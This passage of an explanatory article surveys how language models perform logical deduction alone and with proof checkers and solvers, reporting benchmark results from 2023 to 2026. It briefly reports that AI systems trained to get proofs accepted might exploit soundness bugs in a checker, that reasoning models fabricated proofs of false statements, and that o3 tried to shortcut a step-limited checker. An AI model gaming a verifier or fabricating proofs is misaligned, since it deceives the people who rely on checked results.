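This works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. To check the step "Anne is a teacher", a program looks up rule 5, puts Anne in the place of "whoever", and compares the rule's two conditions with the statements that Anne is curious and that she is kind. If they match, it accepts the step and moves on to the next. The program needs no understanding of English, no judgment about which step is useful, and no knowledge of teachers. Finding a proof does require judgment. If five inferences are available at each of ten steps and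 only one sequence leads to the goal, a blind search may have to try

5^10 = 9,765,625

sequences, while the checker goes through ten steps. For rule bases as simple as Anne's the gap is smaller than this suggests, because a solver can derive each possible conclusion once and store it. It becomes very large in mathematics, where there is no practical way to list everything that follows.

Only the checker has to be trustworthy, and it can be a small conventional program that people can read, test and rewrite independently. People can't examine a model with hundreds of billions of parameters in a comparable way. A proof that passes the checker is as good as any other, even if the model that produced it is usually wrong.

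A checker could also supply something that R1's training lacked, a reward for valid proofs.

Even a checked proof requires some trust in the checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematicians' guide to such claims, mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, an error that can let a checker accept a false proof. It also takes seriously the worry that AI systems trained to get proofs accepted might exploit such bugs. Running several independently written checkers reduces this risk, since a false proof would have to exploit a flaw in each.

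The mathematician Benjamin Friedman has a more basic reservation. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he says that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority" and that he does not know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. This is fair, because a check gives readers a reason to believe a conclusion but may not show them why it is true. A short proof about Anne does both, but a very long formal proof may do only the first.

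A proof also cannot support every answer. "Bob is patient" is unknown, and failing to find a proof is no evidence of this unless the search was exhaustive. A solver that has tried every rule can report that nothing more follows, which a proof checker cannot do. A model would need different evidence, such as two imaginary situations in which all seven statements hold, one where Bob is patient and one where he is not. A program could check those too, but it would not be checking a proof in the usual sense.

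### Models that plan and programs that enforce rigor

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of Language Models With Formal Proofs*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2025) propose that language models explore and suggest proof strategies, while proof assistants or solvers carry them out and enforce rigor. The two would go back and forth, much as a mathematician has an idea first and works out the details later.

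The proposal comes from ProofGrid, Arkoudas and Batzoglou's collection of tests in which models write, check or repair formal proofs. Many models did far worse on its harder problems than on the simple ones. When asked to describe their strategies in English, however, the models often gave a correct strategy even where their formal proof was wrong. The extended report, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion about newer models, whose planning is often surprisingly strong while their formal execution remains brittle.

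One group of ProofGrid problems already uses a version of this division. The model writes a series of intermediate results and cites the earlier statements that each one follows from, but it does not have to spell out the small logical moves in between. The checker tests each step with a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. A step is valid if the cited statements cannot all be true while the new one is false.

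A model could cite all the premises at once and leave the solver to do everything, so Arkoudas and Batzoglou allow at most five cited statements per step. OpenAI's o3 still sometimes tried this shortcut, "proving" the goal in one line from dozens of premises while describing a sound strategy in words. The checker rejects such a proof, which is right for a test of reasoning. Someone who just wants the answer could sensibly give the whole problem to the solver if the solver can handle it. The planner is useful for problems too large or complicated for the solver alone.

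The evidence for the proposal is indirect. A model that describes a strategy well may still be unable to complete the proof with a solver's help, and the 2025 paper does not build the back-and-forth system it recommends. The paper does show why proofs need to be checked. When Arkoudas and Batzoglou asked models to prove statements that did not follow from the premises, most of the reasoning-trained ones fabricated a proof. According to the extended report, models also often write steps they would reject if given the same inference in isolation. This slightly favors the older pipelines too, since it suggests that a model can judge a step better when given it alone.

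The proposed arrangement leaves much more to the model than the pipelines of 2022 did. A single model can plan the entire argument, and the conventional program is included because it is exact. Reasoning-trained models are well suited to this planning, so the proposal gives little support to learned-step pipelines. It is much closer to solver-backed pipelines, but importantly, it lets the model and the solver exchange several attempts.

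Arkoudas and Batzoglou also see a use for checkable proofs in software. Engineers have long been able to prove that a program meets its specification, but the work is so slow and expensive that they mostly reserve it for critical systems. A model that wrote the proof along with the program could make such guarantees common, and the customer would need to trust only the checker and the specification.

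### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence for combining an untrusted prover with a trusted checker. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to have read by the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities nevertheless certified it as correct that day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had also accepted the proof, and two of these checkers have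 been formally proved never to accept a false one. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker took just under 28 minutes to check the whole proof.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, and OpenAI withdrew all three the next day. Xena points out that none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that the formalized results are more reliable, because a single error caused all three withdrawals. A better reason to think so is that a Lean proof containing such an error would not have compiled. But Lean code doesn't always verify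 a manuscript's main theorem. For about 38 of 290 results with Lean code, the code does not state the main theorem, and in some cases it proves only an intermediate result.

These successes depend on formal statements that mathematicians had prepared in advance. Experts had already written and vetted the one for the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, so everyone agreed on what Alpöge's code had to prove. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, names Mathlib, a library of verified mathematics, as the main reason for using Lean. Ordinary questions have no such statement. ProofWriter's rule bases are an exception, because a program wrote them in logic before translating them into English, and the original can serve as the agreed version. Nobody has written a lease or a tenant's file in logic first, so a person or a model has to decide what its sentences mean before a checker can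 use it.

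## Accuracy on the standard tests of up to five steps

In 2023, handing the deduction to a solver clearly improved accuracy. Pan and colleagues tested Logic-LM on 600 ProofWriter questions with a maximum depth of 5. The answers were evenly split between true, false and unknown, so guessing would get a third right. GPT-4 with a chain of thought got 68.11% right. Logic-LM, with GPT-4 as the translator, got 79.66%, a gain of 11.55 points. On LogicalDeduction, a set of 300 puzzles about the order of a few objects, such as books on a shelf, accuracy rose 12.38 points, from 75.25% to 87.63%. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the gain on ProofWriter was 23 points, twice the gain with GPT-4.

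On PrOntoQA, by contrast, adding the solver lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 98.79% to 83.20%. Every translation ran, so the lost accuracy came from translations that were well formed but wrong. GPT-4 could already follow PrOntoQA's simple chains by itself, so translating the problems prevented few errors and introduced new ones. Even in 2023, then, a solver helped only where a model was better at translating problems than at deducing the answers.

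### The same tests with models from 2025

Wang and colleagues tested four newer models, alone and with a solver, on 600 ProofWriter questions of the same kind, 500 five-step PrOntoQA questions and the 300 LogicalDeduction puzzles. A model working alone was told to think step by step and choose an answer. A model working with a solver received a description of the solver's notation and three examples, then translated the problem into that notation for the solver to run. They allowed no retries and no voting over several attempts. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs ± the standard deviation between runs.

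| Model | PrOntoQA, either way | ProofWriter, alone | ProofWriter, solver | LogicalDeduction, alone | LogicalDeduction, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 98.60 ± 0.22% | 98.66 ± 0.00% | 100% | 99.56 ± 0.16% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 96.87 ± 0.09% | 98.61 ± 0.08% | 100% | 99.33 ± 0.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 98.40 ± 0.26% | 98.66 ± 0.00% | 99.67 ± 0.47% | 98.67 ± 0.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 96.43 ± 0.52% | 98.66 ± 0.01% | 100% | 99.67 ± 0.34% |

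On ProofWriter, GPT-5's gain of 0.06 points is well within the variation between runs, and Claude's gain of 0.26 is no larger than one standard deviation. The gains for Gemini (2.23 points) and R1 (1.74) clearly exceed the variation between runs. On LogicalDeduction, Gemini's loss is within that variation. The other three losses exceed it, but each amounts to one to three puzzles out of 300.

Repeated runs on the same questions also don't show how much a score would change with different questions. For an accuracy p on n questions, that uncertainty is roughly

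√(p(1 − p)/n),

which is 0.7 points for 97% on 600 questions. Gemini's gain corresponds to about 13 questions and R1's to about 10, so both are probably real, but small. For the other two models, the solver made no detectable difference on ProofWriter.

Both approaches have improved since 2023. On ProofWriter, the accuracy of solver-backed pipelines rose from about 80% to almost 99%, because the newer models translate better, while that of single models rose from 68% to between 96% and 99%. Wang and colleagues credit the way developers now train models to reason. That is plausible, but their comparison can't separate the effect of this training from the other changes between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

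The pipelines' remaining errors occurred mostly because the model defined the same predicate twice, much like "Quiet" and "Quite" in the earlier example. The single models occasionally made a mistake in a reasoning step. Their freedom to add background knowledge can lead to such mistakes. In one ProofWriter problem, Bob is smart and smart people are green, but the given facts don't establish whether Bob is white. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly derived that Bob is green, but then assumed that a person has only one color and answered that "Bob is white" is false, when the correct answer was "unknown".

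### Examples, retries and the room left for improvement

The translators received three examples, which they need to learn the notation, while the single models received none. When Wang and colleagues gave the single models examples too, GPT-5 rose to 99.57% on ProofWriter, almost a point above its solver-backed version. Gemini rose to 97.33% and R1 to 97.30%, while Claude fell to 97.67%. The solver no longer helped GPT-5, the strongest model, but it still improved the other three by between 1.0 and 1.3 points.

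The ban on retries looks like a more serious handicap, since most solver-backed pipelines repair or compare their translations. Wang and colleagues list the gains earlier systems reported on ProofWriter with such methods, including 18.7 points for CLOVER, which checks the meaning of its translations, and 26.0 for LINC, which takes a majority vote. They also mistakenly list Logic-LM's gain of 11.55 points as a result with repair, though it comes from a table that shows Logic-LM without repair. In a separate test, Pan and colleagues found that repair made no difference on ProofWriter with GPT-4, since nearly all the translations already ran. The loss of repair therefore can't explain why Logic-LM's old advantage has nearly disappeared.

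The pipelines score 98.66% on ProofWriter, missing 8 of the 600 questions, so perfect repair could add at most 1.34 points. Voting could help the single models as well as the pipelines.

Three of the four pipelines have exactly the same score, with almost no variation between runs. This suggests that they fail the same few questions every time, perhaps because of how the software converts the translation for the solver. Faulty questions are a less likely cause, since GPT-5 alone got nearly all 600 right when it had examples. Scores on these tests are now so close to the maximum that they can't be used to rank the two approaches. They show only that any remaining difference on problems of this size is small. In Wang and colleagues' tests with longer proofs, the solver had a clear advantage.

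### PrOntoQA from 2023 to 2025

A second study, *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025), shows when the single models caught up. McGinness and Baumgartner tested three leading models from each of three dates on 300 newly generated PrOntoQA problems, a hundred each with one, two and three steps. The problems include distractors, and their statements contradict general knowledge ("Every feline is a snake"). Guessing would get about half right.

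Each model was tested with up to six prompts. The simplest contained only the problem, and another asked for step-by-step reasoning. The most elaborate described a strategy, such as working forwards from the facts or backwards from the query.

| Model | Date tested | Problem only | Step by step | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | December 2023 | 47% | 65% | 69% |
| Gemini | December 2023 | 48% | 40.7% | 77% |
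| GPT-4 | December 2023 | 83% | 75% | 98.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | September 2024 | 73.3% | 86.3% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus | September 2024 | 83% | 83.7% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4o | September 2024 | 93.3% | 93% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | June 2025 | 94.3% | 95.7% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 100% |
| o3 | June 2025 | 96.7% | 99.7% | 100% |

Scores improved most in the first column, where the models were given only the problem. GPT-4 usually answered with one word, "True" or "False". GPT-4o wrote about 300 tokens, which McGinness and Baumgartner attribute to hidden instructions to reason step by step, and the reasoning-trained models of 2025 often wrote more than a thousand. Scores in the last column changed much less. GPT-4 reached 98.7% in 2023 when its prompt explained how to work backwards from the query, higher than R1's best score. On proofs this short, reasoning training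 mainly removed the need for a person to supply the strategy.

R1's scores show why small differences should be interpreted cautiously. R1 got between 91.7% and 97% right here, depending on the prompt, but 100% in Wang and colleagues' test, where the proofs were longer. The contradictory statements may have confused it. Some responses in the earlier study were also blank or cut short, and McGinness and Baumgartner counted unclear answers as "false". Details like these changed R1's score by more than the solver did on ProofWriter.

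McGinness and Baumgartner also built a pipeline that combines the solver Z3 with much smaller models, of 10 to 14 billion parameters. It scored between 98.3% and 100%, about the same as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its repair method can catch some errors of meaning that Logic-LM's would miss. The pipeline gives Z3 both the query and its negation, and if the two results are the same, the translation must contain an error and the model tries again. Repair raised Phi4's score from 99.3% to 100% but did not change the other two models' scores.

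### Whether the models had seen the questions

Near-perfect scores on public tests may reflect contamination, meaning that the questions or close copies of them were in the training data. PrOntoQA is less exposed to this than most tests because its program can generate new problems. McGinness and Baumgartner also replaced all the category names, properties and personal names in the program with new ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro still got at least 99.3% right with each of their four prompts, so it had evidently not memorized particular sentences.

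Among the small translators, Phi4 and Gemma3 also kept their scores, but Falcon3 fell from 99.7% to 93.0%. Z3 did all the deduction in that pipeline, so the drop must have come from Falcon3's translations. Contamination can therefore inflate a pipeline's score too, although a memorized answer helps a model more when it has to give the answer itself.

Changing the names can't show whether a model has practiced on thousands of puzzles with the same structure, because new names should make little difference to such a model. This practice teaches a real skill, but the skill may not extend to other kinds of deduction. Wang and colleagues think the standard datasets may have become too simple or too familiar.

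ProofWriter is more exposed to contamination than PrOntoQA. Its questions have been public since 2020, and Pan and colleagues released their data in 2023. The renaming test did not cover ProofWriter, so the single models' scores of 96% to 99% may be somewhat inflated. But contamination is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 68%, because models that do so well on freshly generated PrOntoQA problems can clearly carry out short deductions.

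### A baseline from 2023

Some recent papers give a very different impression of what a single model can do. *SymbolLKG* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a solver-backed pipeline that stores a problem's facts and rules as a graph, selects the relevant part, and sends it to one of three solvers. The paper reports accuracy on ProofWriter of 73.60% for the pipeline and 68.11% for a single model using chain of thought.

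The second figure is GPT-4's score from 2023, since the chain-of-thought and Logic-LM scores on all five datasets match Pan and colleagues' GPT-4 results to the second decimal. SymbolLKG runs on Llama-3.3-70B, so its apparent gain of 5.49 points combines the effect of the pipeline with the difference between the two language models. The table has no score for Llama working alone.

Another study suggests that the pipeline may have added nothing on this dataset. In *LogicTree*, He and Roy (2025) gave ProofWriter questions to the same Llama model with an ordinary chain of thought, and the model produced a correct proof for 75.5% of them. Finding a correct proof is harder than getting the answer right, so Llama's answer accuracy was presumably at least that high. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different questions. SymbolLKG's score is also 25 points below that of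 GPT-5 alone and 6 points below Logic-LM's from 2023. Fan and colleagues attribute the gap with Logic-LM to its use of prompts specific to each dataset.

*Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2025) handles the problem better, though not perfectly. It presents a prompt that makes a single model write its reasoning in a semi-formal notation. It too copies GPT-4 scores from older papers, but it names the source of each and reports ordinary chain-of-thought results for every smaller model tested. Some of these baselines are suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B got 57.83% of the ProofWriter questions right with a chain of thought and 60.00% without one, and Qwen3-14B got 62.67% with one. Wang and colleagues measured 90.2% for the larger Qwen3-32B, so the prompts may have lowered the smaller models' scores.

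Two baselines would settle most of this. Testing the pipeline's own language model alone would show whether the pipeline improves accuracy, and testing the best current single model would show whether the pipeline is worth using for someone who only wants correct answers. A GPT-4 score from 2023 provides neither comparison for a system that runs on Llama.

### Learned-step pipelines against o1-mini and o3-mini

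Everything so far concerns solvers. He and Roy's paper also contains the closest thing to a direct test of learned-step pipelines. It compares several of them, including Selection-Inference, LAMBADA and their own LogicTree, with o1-mini and o3-mini, two small reasoning-trained models from OpenAI.

LogicTree has four modules, which are the same language model with different prompts, and a conventional program decides which to call next. On Anne's rule base, it could start from the fact that Anne is young. The first module looks for rules that this fact satisfies at least partly, and finds the rule that young people are curious. The second concludes that Anne is curious, and the program stores this conclusion. The first module then searches for rules that match the new conclusion and finds the one about curious and kind people, which also requires Anne to be kind. The third module looks for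 that fact among everything stored so far and finds it. The fourth compares each new conclusion with the query. If a branch doesn't settle the query, the program goes back and tries another.

He and Roy used five datasets of facts and rules, including ProofWriter and a more varied version of PrOntoQA. They checked the proofs by hand and gave credit only if every step in the chain that settled the query was valid, so their scores are stricter than answer accuracy. These are the averages for three base models:

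| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 51.2% | 72.0% | 73.6% |
| Selection-Inference | 55.8% | 70.4% | 70.6% |
| LAMBADA | 65.5% | 81.6% | 81.1% |
| LogicTree | 75.7% | 95.6% | 93.2% |

With GPT-4o, LogicTree scored 11.1 points higher than o1-mini and 7.6 points higher than o3-mini, which puts o1-mini at about 84.5% and o3-mini at about 88.0%. Both o1-mini and o3-mini therefore scored higher than Selection-Inference and LAMBADA, even when those older pipelines ran on GPT-4o or Llama.

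Selection-Inference fares worst. In 2022 it almost tripled the score of a 7-billion-parameter model. It still helps GPT-4o-mini a little, but with GPT-4o and Llama it does slightly worse than an ordinary chain of thought. According to He and Roy, this is because it starts each round from the whole rule base and need not build on its last conclusion. It therefore often picks premises from which nothing follows, or derives something it already has, until it runs out of rounds. The case for obsolescence holds for this design, because a better language model has removed the benefit.

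LogicTree's result is the best evidence against extending that verdict to every learned-step pipeline. With GPT-4o-mini, however, LogicTree scored 75.7%, well below both reasoning-trained models, so its win required a stronger language model as well as a better search. It also needs many model calls, since it averaged 23.5 reasoning steps per question on ProofWriter and a step can involve several modules. He and Roy did not give the competing models equal computation, as Brown's fairer test would require. They also did not try o3-mini inside LogicTree, which would have shown whether the structure helps a model that already has reasoning training.

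Apparently no one has published a comparison between a learned-step pipeline and the full-size o1, R1 or a later model. Selection-Inference and LAMBADA would very probably score lower than the full-size models, since they already score lower than the small versions. The result for LogicTree is harder to predict. With GPT-4o, it found correct proofs for 97.0% of its ProofWriter questions, while Wang and colleagues' single models answered between 96.4% and 98.6% of theirs correctly. The measures differ and the questions may too, but both sets of scores are so close to 100% that neither approach can be more than a few points ahead in answer accuracy on this dataset.

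## Longer proofs, larger rule bases and irrelevant premises

Single models and solver-backed pipelines score about the same on the public tests, but those tests have at most five steps and average about 18 statements per problem. Researchers have since built much larger problems, and a solver clearly helps on some of them. None of these tests includes a learned-step pipeline, so they measure either what a solver adds or where a single model fails.

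### Compounding error

Small error rates build up in a single model's chain of thought as they do in a fixed pipeline. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n steps are right is

p^n.

If each step of a proof is correct with probability p, independently of the others, a model would get a 17-step proof entirely right 84% of the time when p is 0.99 and 60% of the time when p is 0.97. On a five-step test, the same two models would score 95% and 86%, so the difference between them is much smaller on short tests.

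Real errors cluster, so treating steps as independent is a simplification. A model that misreads one rule may apply the misreading three times, which makes three steps wrong but only one proof. More proofs are then correct than the average step accuracy suggests. The formula also ignores corrections, and with only two or three possible answers, a flawed proof can reach the right answer by luck. On the other hand, each step may become less reliable as the model has more text to search for its next premise.

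*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested 16 small open models on chains of up to 128 rules of the form "if X then Y", for which the correct answer was always "True". At 128 steps, 14 of the models got at least 95% right, which seems to contradict the formula because it would require p to be about 0.9996. Seven of the models could write only 128 tokens, too few to spell out the chain, yet all seven got every 128-step question right. On questions where a premise contradicted the chain and the expected answer was "Indeterminate", these seven almost always failed, usually by answering "True" again. A model that assumed the chain held would score about the same.

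### GPT-5 with and without a solver

Wang and colleagues generated problems of up to 17 steps. A program builds each proof in logic, and a language model then turns the statements into English about an everyday subject such as baking. Each problem's answer is true, false or uncertain. Their appendices identify the single model as GPT-5, which presumably also translated the problems for the solver. The 15 test conditions contain 4,500 problems, so there are apparently 300 at each depth.

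| Steps | GPT-5 alone | With solver | GPT-5 alone, true or false only | With solver, true or false only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% | 92.9% | 94.0% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% | 83.3% | 85.0% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% | 67.2% | 74.7% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% | 36.5% | 57.5% |

The solver's lead is less than one point on problems of up to five steps, then grows to about 5, 8 and 14 points as the problems get longer. At the greatest depth, the pipeline retains 76.7% of its accuracy on the shortest problems, while GPT-5 alone retains 62.2%.

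These overall scores overstate both systems' ability, because "uncertain" is the natural answer for a system that has failed to find a proof, and it is correct for about 40% of the deepest problems. GPT-5 on its own got 94% of those right, but only 43% of the true ones and 29% of the false ones. The last two columns of the table leave out the uncertain problems, using the accuracies that Wang and colleagues report for each answer. Without them, the solver leads by 21 points at the greatest depth.

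Differences in the mix of answers can distort comparisons of accuracy across proof depths. In ProofWriter, the share of questions whose answer is "unknown" falls from 69% at depth 0 to 3% at depth 5, according to *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026). Unless researchers balance the answers at each depth, a model that always answered "unknown" would seem to get much worse at deduction as the proofs got longer.

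GPT-5's results on the true and false questions follow the compounding formula quite closely. With p = 0.95 and n in the middle of each range, the formula gives 93%, 81%, 68%, 55% and 45%. The measured accuracy stays within two points of these figures for up to nine steps and then falls faster. Wang and colleagues had four language models classify a sample of GPT-5's mistakes. Of the 40 in the deepest range, 33 were reasoning errors, two relied on invented facts, and five had empty or incoherent reasoning.

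The pipeline also gets worse as problems get longer, although its solver deduces perfectly. Wang and colleagues attribute this to translation, because the language model has more chances to name a property inconsistently or apply a rule to the wrong thing.

The problems also differ from Anne's in the kind of inference they require. In one of the deepest, the reader has to work out whether a baker called Mason measures precisely or mixes ingredients. If he mixed them, he would bake a cake, sell products and have customers. He has no customers, so he must measure precisely. Anne's proof doesn't require ruling out an alternative in this way. GPT-5 gave no reasoning for the Mason problem. Some of the decline may therefore come from harder kinds of inference or abandoned attempts rather than from length.

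The way the problems were selected probably helped GPT-5. To remove faulty English, Wang and colleagues had a language model answer each problem and discarded those on which it disagreed with the solver, which would also have removed sound problems that were too hard for the model. The solver may have been helped because the problems were generated from logic, and such text is likely to be easier to turn back into logic than ordinary writing. Wang and colleagues therefore call the solver's lead an upper bound. That may be too cautious, since they allowed the pipeline no retries.

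They also added distractors to the problems of six to nine steps. Copies of facts and rules with other people's names had no consistent effect: GPT-5 on its own stayed between 80% and 84%, and the pipeline between 85% and 87%. As they added more rules that led to valid but useless conclusions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.0% to 77.0% and the pipeline's from 86.7% to 83.7%. Useless conclusions don't change a solver's answer, but the language model still has to translate the rules that produce them.

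### Newer models on problems of depth 20

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QMFOL*, tested newer models on QMFOLBench, a set of 2,880 generated problems. Their program starts with a chain of 5, 10, 15 or 20 rules. It then widens the rules by adding between 5 and 20 further conditions (joined by "and") or alternatives (joined by "or"). A tiny version with two rules and two additions could be:

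- The young are curious.
- Whoever is curious and kind is a teacher or a student.

Together, these mean anyone who is young and kind is a teacher or a student. Suppose Anne is kind and not a student. Then "If Anne is young, she is a teacher" is true, and "Anne is young and not a teacher" is false. If the facts state only that Anne is young and kind, "Anne is a teacher" is unknown. The program can also add up to 20 distractor rules that share properties with the real ones but do not affect any answer.

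| Model | All problems | No distractors | 20 distractors | False queries answered "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.03% | 99.65% | 98.78% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 97.40% | 98.09% | 96.35% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.19% | 97.22% | 87.85% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.03% | 85.94% | 76.56% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.47% | 76.74% | 50.35% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 60.31% | 68.06% | 54.69% | 87.7% |

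Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 remained stable even when depth and width were both 20. GPT-5.4 scored 37 points lower with reasoning turned off, so much of its performance depends on the long chain of thought. Results also varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also reasoned at high effort, got a fifth of the problems wrong.

Most of the reasoning-trained models got at least 98% of the true queries right and made their mistakes on the others. To recognize a false query, a model has to derive the opposite of what it was asked about. In one problem, the query was whether any animal builds nests, has no stripes and has webbed feet. The premises imply that an animal with webbed feet and no stripes cannot build nests, so the answer is false. GPT-5.4 found no proof that such an animal exists, missed the proof that it cannot, and answered "unknown". The false queries also differ in form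 from the true ones, which may account for part of the gap.

When the correct answer was "unknown", models sometimes relied on outside knowledge to give a different one. One problem included the premise that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the query was whether it follows that no natural number is a Mersenne number. DeepSeek-V3.2 used the fact that Mersenne numbers are odd, which was not in the premises, and answered "true". It scored 96.67% on problems about universities but only 77.92% on problems about mathematics, where it had more outside knowledge to misapply.

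Distractors reduce accuracy by more than their added length explains. When Zheng and colleagues added about 600 tokens of meaningless filler to the problems without distractors, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only from 76.74% to 75.69%. Twenty distractor rules of about the same total length reduced it to 50.35%.

Zheng and colleagues did not test a pipeline, so their results cannot show whether a solver would have helped. A solver could have added at most one point to Gemini's score and 2.6 to GPT-5.4's. The problems would also suit a solver unusually well, because a language model had already translated each of them into logic successfully. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the English versions and translated them back into logic, and Zheng and colleagues kept only the problems for which a theorem prover then returned the right answer.

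GPT-5.4 did far better on these problems than GPT-5 did on Wang and colleagues' deepest ones. The newer model may reason better, or these problems may be easier, but nobody seems to have run both models on both sets. A solver's 14-point lead with GPT-5 may therefore no longer hold for the best models of 2026.

### Rule bases with thousands of statements

The newer models still fail on larger problems. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) tested eight reasoning-trained models on rule bases written in Prolog, a programming language based on facts and if-then rules. Each rule base comes with one query that can be proved and one that cannot, because the generator has altered a single necessary fact. Guessing would therefore answer half the queries correctly.

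The depth, which goes up to 22, is the height of the proof tree. Most rules have several conditions that need proofs of their own, so a proof can have many more steps than its depth. A typical rule base has 95 rules at depth 10, 1,820 at depth 20, and about 2,400 rules and 6,400 facts at depth 22. Since the proof needs every rule, a depth-20 proof takes about 1,800 inferences.

All the models did well on shallow problems, but most were close to guessing beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well as GPT-5.5, the best model, until depth 12, but was near chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16 and fell to 67% at depth 20. At depth 16, a proof takes more than 600 inferences, and even a model that got 99.9% of them right would complete only about half of these proofs without an error. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may stay accurate at greater depths.

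Beyond that point, the models increasingly answered that the query was unprovable, whether or not it was, and they seem to have stopped working through the proof. GPT-5.5, Claude and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average even when the rule base was 62,000 tokens long. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries, citing missing facts or rules that were actually present. It correctly rejected 91 of the unprovable ones, but identified the missing fact in only 11% of those cases. Some of the smaller models instead reached their output limit, so a higher limit might have helped them.

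Depth and length increase together in this test. To separate them, Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked four open models questions of different depths about the same rule bases of about 2,600 tokens. Average accuracy fell from 85.5% at depth 0, where a listed fact answers the question, to 68.3% at depth 10. With very short rule bases, the same models had answered 99.1% of depth-0 questions correctly, so the longer rule bases lowered their accuracy by almost 14 points on questions that required no inference. Nearly all the additional statements were distractors for those questions, so the drop is consistent with Zheng and colleagues' finding that irrelevant rules reduce accuracy much more than filler does.

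SWI-Prolog, a conventional Prolog program, answers even the largest of these queries in about half a second. A language model that could run it would only have to submit the file. These problems make the clearest case for a solver, but they also favor it the most, because they are already written in its language. If the 2,400 rules were in English and a model had a 99.9% chance of translating each one correctly, it would have only about a 9% chance of translating them all without error.

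### Puzzles that need search

Once a program has validly derived a conclusion from a rule base like Anne's, such as that Anne is curious, no later step can overturn it. A puzzle solver, however, often has to try a possibility, find that it leads to a contradiction and go back.

A Zebra puzzle, for example, describes a row of houses whose occupants differ in features such as name, pet and favorite drink. The clues leave exactly one possible arrangement. With h houses and f features, there are (h!)^f arrangements to choose from. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, compared models reasoning in English with GPT-4o writing a Python program for a solver. These are the results for square puzzles:

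| Houses × features | Possible arrangements | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in English | GPT-4o with solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 × 3 | 216 | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| 4 × 4 | 331,776 | 10% | 75% |
| 5 × 5 | 25 billion | 0% | 42.5% |
| 6 × 6 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 0% | 12.5% |

Across all puzzle sizes, GPT-4o solved 28.2% of the puzzles in English and 71.7% with the solver. Without a worked example of how to write the clues as constraints, the solver score dropped to 38.1%. None of these models was reasoning-trained, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The solver's advantage was also specific to this kind of problem. On science questions in ordinary English, GPT-4o scored 81.8% with a chain of thought and 27.4% when it had to write Prolog, because it often left out the unstated rules that a reader would supply.

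*SymStep* (2026), a later design, divides the work differently. The language model proposes each step of a logic puzzle, and a conventional program checks it, fills in what follows and suggests which part to tackle next. This prevents unnoticed mistakes from spreading and helps when the model repeats steps without making progress. Neither ordinary chain of thought nor Logic-LM solved any of the puzzles in *SymStep*'s largest set.

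Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, trained the language model itself to use solvers. They started with versions of Qwen3.5 that have 4 and 9 billion parameters, and gave them 1,260 examples of problems with working solver programs. Reinforcement learning followed on 1,575 puzzles from SAT-Bench. Each of these began as a random logical formula, whose parts a language model expressed as constraints in English. The question is whether all the constraints can hold at once. Before answering, the model can write a program, run it, read the result and try again. Its reward is

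r = r_format + r_correct + r_tool + r_equiv.

An answer in the right format earns 0.1, and so does a working program that uses the solver assigned to that puzzle. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses slightly more than 1, so guessing between yes and no gives a negative reward on average. The last term is 1 if the model's formula is equivalent to the original, which the solver Z3 tests by searching for a case that satisfies one formula but not the other. The reward therefore also covers the translation into logic, unlike R1's.

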